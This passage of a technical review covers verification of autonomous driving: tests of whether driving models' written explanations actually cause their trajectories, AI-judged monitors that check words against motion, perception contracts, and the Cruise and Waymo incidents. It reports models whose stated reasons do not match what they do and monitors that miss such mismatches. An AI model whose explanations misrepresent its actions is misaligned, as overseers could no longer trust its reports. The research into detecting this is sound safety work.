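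In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a scene where the car accelerates through a green light and replaced the model's explanation with five incompatible ones, including an emergency stop for a red light, a left turn and a right turn. A model that used its explanation should have produced five different paths. Alpamayo 1.5 produced almost identical paths, even when the researchers also hid the camera input and the car's past motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to the text only when its camera input was hidden.

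This result comes from one nuScenes scene, and Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye. The images were half a second apart, but according to NVIDIA, the Alpamayo 1.5 developers tested the model only with images a tenth of a second apart, so it may have behaved unusually. It's also unclear whether a car should brake for a red light described in a sentence when its cameras show green.

The main part of *CausalDriveBench* asks 13 models 7,285 questions about what is influencing the car and what would happen if the scene were different. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it was built from, answered 70.6 per cent. Guessing would give 45.8 per cent, but answers the software could not parse counted as wrong. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement lowered Alpamayo's score, because it penalises explanations that don't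 match typical driving, including correct explanations of unusual situations. They base this on a comparison of three models with different rewards, and did not retrain any of them.

### Evidence that the words matter

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) summarises two other studies that found a closer connection. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. It measured whether a stated intention to accelerate, hold speed or slow down matched the car's action, and it also intervened on the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally affects its actions, while ORION's only accompanies them.

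In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. When the disturbance changed the explanation, the trajectory deviated 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same.

The results of *VLADriveBench* and Manalu and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that interventions on the reasoning affect Alpamayo 1.5 and have little or no effect on ORION. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the words have an effect, while Manalu and colleagues asked how large it is compared with the effect of the cameras. A stated reason can affect the motion but too weakly to explain it well. *VLADriveBench* also compared words and actions by speed, which a bend in the road doesn't distort, whereas the coin-toss result concerns left and right.

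The clearest conflict is with the masking test, in which Alpamayo 1.5 ignored every injected explanation. In both studies, removing the text barely changed this model's trajectory. They differ on the effect of wrong text, for which the 349 events are stronger evidence than the single scene. An average change of 0.6 m is also consistent with no change in many individual scenes.

The factor of 5.3 is a different kind of evidence because Priyadershi and Frtunikj changed the sensor input, not the text. If fog hides a pedestrian, for example, the explanation may no longer mention the pedestrian and the car may no longer slow down, but the fog causes both changes. They could therefore have got the same result even if the trajectory network never used the explanation. The result does show that a sudden change in the explanation is a useful warning that the motion has changed too, which is how they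 propose to use it.

Reinforcement learning may improve a model's driving without improving its stated reasons. Yu and colleagues cite a human evaluation by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), which found that this training often improved the trajectories of Alpamayo models while their reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Using the sentence as a specification

A sentence can be useful even if it does not cause the motion. Yu and colleagues treat the sentence as a specification of what the trajectory should do, and check the trajectory against it while the car is driving. Engineers and lawyers wrote the formulas in earlier sections, but here the model generates a new specification with every plan, so someone first has to check whether the specification is good.

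Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations, each paired with a trajectory, from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. They called an explanation reliable if its claims about the scene were true, its manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the claims. Fifty explanations were unreliable, and 43 of those made a claim that the images did not support, such as placing a car directly ahead when it was in the next lane.

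| Stated decision | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate for yielding reliably, but the pattern makes sense. Keeping a lane requires the model to recognise what is in front of it, while yielding requires it to judge who has priority and whether a gap is large enough.

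Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 were paired with a trajectory that did not match the explanation. The model therefore described the scene correctly, chose a safe manoeuvre and then planned it in only 74 of the 150 pairs. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so this is not a rate for ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second checked ten.

### Why a monitor needs the lane

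Finding the 26 mismatches automatically is difficult because the sentence refers to lanes while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the middle to 0.54 m left of it. But because the road curved right, the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, so the coordinates alone appear to contradict the sentence.

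Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The simplest converts the text and the trajectory into labels and compares them. It is their reconstruction of the check that NVIDIA used as a training reward, though the original may differ. The other two use an AI model to judge whether the text and the trajectory match. One gives the model only the coordinates and speeds, and the other adds the distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map.

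| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 9 | 13 |
| Coordinates, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Coordinates and lane, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Coordinates and lane, judged by Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 |

Lane data helped all four judges that Yu and colleagues tried, mainly by removing false alarms on bends. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, which they also adapted to the new data. With lane data, even a small model that runs on one graphics card did better than Opus 5.5 did without it. Matching labels gave weak results, so if NVIDIA's training reward resembles this reconstruction, a model could score well on agreement and still have many mismatches between its words and its motion.

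Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the judges, took 3.75 seconds per plan, and the small local model took 30 seconds. Only Jev, which returns probabilities and writes no text, was nearly fast enough, at about a tenth of a second per plan. However, it raised a false alarm on 22 of the 74 consistent plans.

None of these monitors can properly check "yield" because their data contain no other vehicles. In the merging case, the data showed that the ego vehicle slowed down, but not whether it left room. The same gap can also lead monitors to reject acceptable plans. One judge rejected a plan to keep distance from a slow car because the ego vehicle sped up slightly, from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s, although the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

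### Consistent but unsafe

Of the 26 inconsistent trajectories, 7 were unsafe (27 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3 per cent). If consistency were unrelated to safety, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in a thousand samples. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, even though most of the inconsistent trajectories were safe.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that a plan is safe. In a second set of 15 unsafe plans, which Yu and colleagues picked from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text exactly. A sentence such as "slow down for the red light" is as loose as Commit2Drive's SLOW class, so a car that brakes a little and drives through may satisfy it. If the model has misread the scene, the sentence and the trajectory can share the mistake. They can also agree on a dangerous manoeuvre, such as overtaking into the path of an oncoming vehicle.

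Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on explanations that people had already found reliable. The 50 pairs they excluded contained 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories, and no annotator would be there to remove such pairs during real driving. They also did not let the alarms influence the driving, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would prevent accidents.

A reachable-set check is a better test of safety than checking whether the motion matches the explanation, because it compares the motion with the places other road users could be, regardless of the explanation. But if the explanation mentions a pedestrian who is missing from the object list, and the trajectory does not slow down, a consistency monitor could detect the mismatch while the reachable-set check would accept the plan.

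### Reasons taken from a rule-based planner

People and language models usually write the explanations in training data after the drive, so an explanation may not be the real reason for the recorded motion. Neuro-Symbolic Drive avoids this problem by training on records of rule-based planners. Gao and colleagues used three planners. One follows the car ahead using the Intelligent Driver Model, another adds a rule for changing lanes, and the third is PDM-Closed, which generates candidate trajectories, discards unsafe ones and scores the rest.

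A program converts each record into text with the same four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates considered and the decision. Gao and colleagues used the planner that had driven best in each type of situation, then trained a four-billion-parameter model to write the text before the trajectory.

| Training text | Error after 3 s, three cameras | Error after 3 s, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
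| None | 0.47 m | 0.54 m |
| Concise reasoning | 0.28 m | 0.27 m |
| Detailed reasoning | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |

In the training records, the stated reason causes the motion, but the lower error does not show that this is also true of the trained network. The error is the average distance from the planner's trajectory, so it measures how well the network imitates the planner. Learning to write down the gap and the active constraint may teach the network to extract those facts from the images, which could improve its trajectory even if it ignored the text while driving. Writing more text also gives the network more steps of computation before it produces a trajectory. Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these explanations from the possibility that the stated reason causes the motion, because it changes the text used in training but never edits the text that the finished model writes.

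Such an edit would be more informative here than it was for Alpamayo, because a rule-based planner can show how the car should respond. When Manalu and colleagues changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", nobody could say exactly how far the car should have moved. Here, a researcher could change the gap to the car ahead in the network's written reasoning from 40 to 20 m, give the planner the same false gap, and see how hard the planner brakes. If the network used its reasoning as the planner does, it would brake about as hard. If it kept to its original path, its reasons would accurately describe the planner but would not cause its own driving.

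Even if a model's stated reasons fully determined its motion, they would be only as good as the planner behind them. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on the lane-changing planner alone, the model's error rose to 3.6 m because that planner handles turns and junctions badly. They did not run closed-loop tests of the trained models, and they recommend both these tests and formal verification before anyone relies on such a model in traffic.

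## Control from camera images: proofs that include perception

The proofs in earlier sections start from measured positions and speeds. A car that steers by camera has to estimate them from images, usually with a neural network, so a proof about the whole car has to allow for the network's errors.

### Why pixels are harder than numbers

Suppose a car is pointing straight along the road and the lane centre is 0.3 m to its left. If the controller receives the number 0.3, verification is just arithmetic. A solver can check, for a whole range of distances at once, whether the steering command brings the car back to the centre.

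If the controller receives an image, a proof must cover, for example, every image in which the lane centre is 0.3 m to the left. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each image is a list of 393,216 numbers. The lists that fit this description include images of wet roads, worn paint and tree shadows, and nobody has a formula that identifies them all. Network verifiers can prove a weaker property, local robustness, which means that small changes to one image hardly change the output, but the output for the original image may already be wrong.

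Researchers have written exact camera models for very simple scenes. The largest images that Hsieh, Li and colleagues found in such a study were black and white and 16 by 16 pixels (*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, 2022).

### The error a controller can tolerate

Hsieh and colleagues specify the network's error instead of its images. For each position of the car, they calculate how wrong the estimate can be before the controller makes a harmful move. Their main test case is a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, driving at 2.8 m/s in a straight lane 4 m wide. LaneNet and some geometry provide estimates of d, the distance to the lane centre, and ψ, the angle between the car and the lane. Ten times a second, the controller sets the steering angle to

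δ = ψ + arctan(0.45·d / 2.8),

up to a limit of 35° either way.

The invariant is that the tracking error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never grows. A car that starts within 1.2 m of the lane's centre and 15° of its direction has an initial error of at most 1.23. If the error never grows, the car stays within 1.23 m of the centre, which is 2 m from the lane's edge.

For the car with d = 0.3 and ψ = 0, correct estimates give a steering angle δ of 2.8° towards the centre. Over one time step, the tracking error grows only if the car steers away from the centre, so any estimate that makes δ zero or positive is harmless. The distance estimate can therefore be as low as zero if the angle estimate is correct. An angle error of just over 2.8° in the wrong direction breaks the invariant even when the distance estimate is correct.

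Hsieh and colleagues automate this calculation for up to 160 regions, each covering 0.3 m of position and as little as 1.5° of angle. In each region they fit a linear function to LaneNet's estimates to capture its typical bias. An optimiser then finds the smallest deviation from the fitted value that would break the invariant somewhere in the region, and this sets the radius of a circle of tolerable estimates. Circles are simple but exclude some harmless estimates. In the example, an unbiased network would get a radius of 0.048, which allows a distance error of only 4.8 cm, although underestimating the distance by 30 cm would do no harm.

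These circles then replace the camera and LaneNet in the model, so the controller may receive any estimate inside the circle. The researchers used CBMC, a program checker, to verify the controller's C code together with the plant model. This proves that the invariant holds if LaneNet's estimates always lie in the circles.

### How often the network complies

Nobody can prove the "if" part, so Hsieh and colleagues measured it. They generated at least 300 simulated images per region, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and counted how many estimates fell inside the circle. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

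true share ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/α) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − α. For N = 300 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.062, so a measured 95 per cent supports a claim of at least 88.8 per cent. This holds for one region at a time. To make the claim for all 160 regions at once with the same confidence, the margin has to increase to about 0.11.

In the finest grid, several regions exceeded 90 per cent. Some of the worst results came from the safest position, where the car is centred and aligned, because even a tiny estimation error there makes the tracking error grow. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues tried other definitions of the tracking error in an earlier version of the study, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), and the weak regions moved accordingly. This showed that the strict invariant was the cause, rather than poor vision. When the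 researchers required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the weak regions in the middle disappeared, but those where the car is in real danger, near the edge and pointing outwards, remained.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Every estimate in the circle preserves the invariant | Proof, for the plant model and the controller's code |
| LaneNet's estimates lie in the circle | At least 300 simulated images per region |
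| Real roads look like the simulated ones | Assumption |

Even at 90 per cent compliance, about one estimate per second falls outside the circle. Many of these would do no harm, because the circles are drawn so cautiously. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of estimates inside the circle as a probability of safety, since they tested evenly spread positions and conditions, which real driving does not produce.

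### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* replaces the circle with a more flexible formula. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a formula about the true value and the estimate. Whenever the formula is true, the controller's action preserves the invariant. Nautilus magazine compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading 5 mph below the limit never speeds.

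Their main theorem requires a proof of the invariant for perfect perception, a plant model that covers everything the real vehicle and road can do, and a network that satisfies the contract in every state the car can reach.

Astorga and colleagues learned contracts from 24,144 simulated images of the same driving task. A decision-tree program generates a formula that accepts all the harmless errors in the images. An optimiser then searches for an estimate that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant, and any counterexample goes back to the decision-tree program. With a relaxed invariant and speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the software found contracts for all 40 regions. In ten of these, LaneNet had made harmful errors, so the contracts there describe what a better network would have to achieve. The proofs also have a small gap, because rounding sometimes led the optimiser to return only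 false counterexamples. The researchers then accepted the contract, though they concede this is technically not a proof.

On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates 99.89 per cent of the time in the 30 good regions and 88.57 per cent in the others. These figures do not measure the car's safety. When the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller steered off the road.

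One test image shows a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, drifting towards the middle lane. LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller held its course when it should have steered right. At low speed this did not break the invariant, but at higher speed it would have. A monitor that checked only the invariant would have accepted LaneNet's estimate at low speed, but the contract rejects it because the contract covers the whole speed range. However, engineers can check a contract only where extra sensors measure the car's true position, such as on a test track.

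### From misread images to a failed trip

As Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out, a contract cannot quantify safety when the network violates it. The alternative is to include the network's error rates in the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The researchers sorted these outputs into five position classes and three heading classes, then used 11,108 images to count how often TaxiNet confused them. The resulting table is a *confusion matrix*. The one for heading is:

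| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35°. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

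The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. In the first step, the position and heading errors together give a 27 per cent probability that the controller wrongly turns it right. After that, the probability that it turns right again and exceeds the limit in the second step is 3.7 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 1 per cent, and the matching path to the left adds almost nothing. This is not an estimate for a real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that one wrong turn moves the aircraft into a new class for both position and heading.

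Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that inspects the network's internal values and rejects suspicious images. It rejected 17.9 per cent of all images, and the heading estimate was 76 per cent accurate on the rest, compared with 70 per cent without the guard. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. Ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million if rejections were independent, but glare that causes the first rejection will probably cause the next nine too.

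This problem affects any calculation that goes from single images to whole trips. Suppose a car makes ten estimates a second for an hour, or 36,000 in total, and one in 1,000 is badly wrong. The car leaves its lane only when five estimates in a row are bad. If errors are independent, the probability of five in a row from a given moment is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability over the whole trip is about 4 in 100 billion. Now suppose the error rate per image is the same, but the bad estimates come in bursts of 50, each caused by five seconds of low sun. The expected 36 bad estimates per hour then amount to 0.72 bursts, and the probability of at least one burst, which would make the car leave its lane, is 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51 per cent.

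Păsăreanu and colleagues state their assumption openly: the test images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. Watson and colleagues relax it by using a separate confusion matrix for each condition. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent in bright images and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. For a bright stretch followed by a dark one, the failure probability is

b₁ + A₁b₂

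where b₁ and b₂ list the failure probabilities of the two stretches for each starting state, and A₁ contains the probabilities of finishing the bright stretch safely in each state. They also derive bounds that hold for any order of bright and dark stretches. This accounts for errors that cluster because it is dark. Within a stretch, the model still treats errors as independent, so it would not represent a reflection that misleads the network for ten images in a row.

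The measured percentages are also uncertain because they come from a finite sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for this, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours of computing.

### The embedding gap

Even when a network receives plain numbers, software usually first converts them from units such as metres into unitless values, because networks learn best from inputs scaled to a standard range. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about meaningful quantities with proofs about these scaled values. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write a requirement once, in metres, and translates it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou and a statement for the theorem prover Agda.

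Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 m per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. It must satisfy

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25.

The scaling is (x + 4)/8, so Marabou checks inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer writing the queries by hand could easily check the wrong range.

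The requirement looks arbitrary, but it makes the safety proof short. After substitution into the equations of motion, the current and previous positions cancel out, and the next position is

change in wind − 2·(current sensor error) + previous sensor error + (c + 2x − y).

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the fourth is less than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 m from the centre and therefore on the road, whose edge is at 3 m. Agda checks this argument for every time step, relying on Marabou's verification of the network. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

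With a sensor error of up to 0.5 m, the same sum would be 3.75 m and the proof would fail. If the sensor were a camera with a neural network, the 0.25 m limit would be a perception contract, and nobody could prove it. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle does not easily apply to computer vision, where correctness has no clear definition. The proof also assumes that the network calculates exactly, although real networks round their numbers.

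### Monitors that allow for sensor error

A runtime monitor has to work with measurements, which may differ from the true state. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended ModelPlex, the method behind the motorway monitor, to handle limited errors in sensors and actuators. The extended monitor must allow for the true values that a measurement could represent. In the merging case, holding speed requires a gap of 39.6 m. If the range measurement can be off by 2 m, the monitor should approve holding speed only when the reading is at least 41.6 m. When no sensor measures a quantity, the monitor has to infer it from how other quantities change over time.

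Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback controller preserves the invariant if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. When the monitor instead detects that the car is not moving as the model predicts, the guarantee holds only if the fallback acts from the start of the deviation, which may already have passed.

Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. If LaneNet kept missing the third lane in the earlier example, its estimates would still describe a plausible drive in the wrong lane, so a monitor that compared them with the model might not flag an error.

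An ordinary contract starts from the true value, which is not available to a car on the road. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead learns to map each estimate to a set that probably contains the true value, so that the controller can allow for the uncertainty. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also infers the possible true states from the network's output, then uses a risk heuristic to correct the estimate while the system is running. Both depend on contracts learned from data, so they can fail in conditions that the data do not cover.

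### New weather, places and cameras

Contracts and confusion matrices need only a network's outputs, so they work for networks of any size. Their weakness is that they depend on the choice of test images. A designer who used TaxiNet's bright-light matrix after dark would assume a heading error rate of 8.75 per cent when the real rate was 46.13 per cent. Collecting more bright images would narrow the confidence interval without revealing the mistake. The LaneNet tests covered only straight simulated roads by day and at dawn, so they provide no evidence about bends, rain or night.

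Some recent work replaces the camera with a network that generates images. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the generator produces a single image for each physical state, which lets a verifier compute reachable sets through the image, the controller and the motion. The same position on a road can look very different from one day to the next, so *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds random inputs that let one state produce many images. Its procedure looks for failures by random sampling before computing bounds, and sampling found most of the failing trajectories in the experiments. Both papers prove properties of generated images, and only tests can show how well those images represent real ones.

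Other researchers try to determine the conditions in which a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates, and finds that a low sun could make the vision-based control unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts to find the range of environmental conditions in which a visual landing system remains stable, using both Google Earth and rendered images. An aircraft or car that relies on such a result must also be able to recognise when conditions are outside that range.

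A change to the camera can affect every image. If a knock turned the GEM's camera by 3°, every angle estimate would shift by about 3°, which is more than the 2.8° that the controller could tolerate in the example above. By the steering formula, the car would settle about 33 cm from the lane centre, still well inside its lane. Engineers would have to measure LaneNet's compliance again, however, because the earlier figures were measured with the camera pointing straight ahead.

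## A correct manoeuvre from a false belief: the Cruise accident of October 2023

A lane-keeping controller can tolerate a position error of a few centimetres, but a classification error is more serious because it can lead the vehicle to choose the wrong manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Its software had classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and its rules required it to pull over after that kind of side impact.

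The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and drew safety lessons that the two firms had considered outside their remit.

### The accident, second by second

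The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table start from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

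| Time | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | The software loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections | – |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
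| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its prediction network forecast that she would be out of the way in time. At −4.8 seconds, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.

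According to Exponent, braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided the second impact. The stopping-distance formula makes this plausible. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 4.2 m. The pedestrian was 6.6 m away, which left about 0.28 seconds for the brakes to respond, but the software took 0.53 seconds just to issue the command. A human driver who reacted only at that moment would also have hit her, since Exponent puts the usual response to an obvious hazard at up to 1.5 seconds. Some drivers might have slowed earlier, when they saw the Nissan hit her.

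The pull-over then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

### From frontal impact to side impact

Cruise's collision software sorted impacts by the type of object, the part of the car it hit, and the likely severity. It divided objects into vulnerable road users and a second type that covered motor vehicles and other large objects. Anything unclassified counted as a vulnerable road user, so the software could treat the impact as one with a person even though it had lost track of the pedestrian, but it misidentified the part of the car that was hit.

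According to Exponent, as quoted in The Autopian (2024), the lidar sensors could hardly detect the pedestrian just before the impact because only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. From these patchy detections, the software placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but because it inferred a side impact, it chose a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

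The car had started dragging the pedestrian because of a false belief, and it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) in search of a place to stop. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, which the diagnostics wrongly registered as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's summary of the investigation.

The system clearly failed the grounding obligation that predicates must be true of the road. The predicate "side impact" was false, and the map wrongly implied that there was another lane to the right. The system did not fail the obligation on motion in the same way, because the car began the manoeuvre that the software had selected.

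It is more debatable whether the rule captured its intended meaning. Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible if moving the car will not hurt anyone, and Cruise's software used the location of the impact as part of its test for this. But even a correctly identified side impact does not show that moving is safe, because a person hit by the side of a car can fall in front of a rear wheel. Koopman recommends that the car move only once the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, is unambiguous. The proven pull-over from the work on responsibility-sensitive safety would not have helped, because its model includes other cars but no people under the ego vehicle.

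### Proving what an agent will choose

Some proofs deliberately cover only the decision. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, study *rational agents*, programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a statement that the program has stored and acts on, and it may be incomplete or wrong. They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This replaces the usual safety formula

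□ ¬bad

with

□ B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes that".

The engineer first writes the decision-making part as an agent program and works out which perceptions it can receive. A *model checker*, a tool that explores all possible executions, then runs the agent with every combination of those perceptions and tests the formula each time. Some model checkers can check the actual program, so nobody has to trust a separate model of it. Other methods analyse the continuous control, and the argument uses their results as theorems about what each action does.

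This separation makes the problem much smaller, because an agent has a finite number of choices, while their effects in the world are typically infinite. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They state that the guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects.

A simplified version of Cruise's collision response shows what that means. Suppose the agent receives one of four impact locations (front, rear, left or right) and one of two object types, giving eight combinations. It makes an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a vulnerable road user and pulls over after a side impact. The requirement is

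□( B(person hit in front) ⇒ car stays where it is ).

The model checker tries all eight combinations and finds no violation. On 2 October the agent would have believed "person hit on the left", so the condition before the arrow would have been false. The requirement would therefore have allowed the car to move, and the proof would still have been valid while the car dragged the pedestrian.

A conclusion about the road needs a further statement:

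person hit in front ⇒ B(person hit in front).

Together, the two formulas imply that the car stays put whenever it has hit a person in front. Dennis and colleagues let engineers add such assumptions about the environment after model checking, as separate logical statements. This keeps the assumptions visible, whereas a detailed model of the whole system can hide them. But the assumption still needs evidence, as a perception contract does, and in San Francisco it was false.

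The method could also have exposed the weakness in the rules before the accident if an engineer had required that the car never move after hitting a person unless the agent believes that nobody is under it. The simplified agent fails this test because it pulls over after a side impact without having that belief. However, someone would have had to think of the requirement. Even after the accident, Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing a regulator's questions about anticipating such events.

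### What would have prevented the dragging

A runtime monitor could have checked the belief against other evidence. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. The anti-lock brakes also reacted when the wheel ran over her, 1.6 seconds before the car moved again. An object hit by the side of a car should not normally pass under its front wheel. Potholes and kerbs can cause similar signals, so the monitor would raise false alarms, but after a collision a false alarm would only keep the car stationary.

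The car could also have stayed where it was, which was acceptable whether the impact was at the side or the front. After a side impact, staying put blocks a lane and carries some risk of a rear-end collision, but after a frontal impact it avoids dragging someone. If engineers consider dragging a person 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, pulling over is justified only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A classifier that has just lost track of a pedestrian cannot support that much confidence.

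Koopman would prefer the car to wait for remote assistance by default after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design.

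Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 driving systems, all with the defect. Cruise submitted the official filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), five days later. The remedy was an update to the collision-detection software, and Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same accident. It did not explain whether the update identified frontal impacts more reliably or kept the car stationary when the type of impact was uncertain. Only the second change would protect a pedestrian whose position the software still got wrong.

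### Waymo and the school buses

Cruise's designers had to decide what a car should do after an unusual collision. The rule for school buses is much clearer. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in late 2025.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The cars were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes inferred that it might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067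 systems, on 10 December.

This failure combined a doubtful predicate, "I am impeding the bus", with the wrong priority order for two rules. The remedy changed the order so that the car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Under a lexicographic order of this kind, a false belief about being in the way does no harm. A runtime monitor for "stay stopped until the signals are off" might also have caught these cases without better perception, since the cars had already started to yield to the bus.

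NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes an error that the new priority order would not have prevented. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", which removed the reason for stopping, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waiting for a person by default would probably have helped in San Francisco, but in Austin it introduced the false belief.

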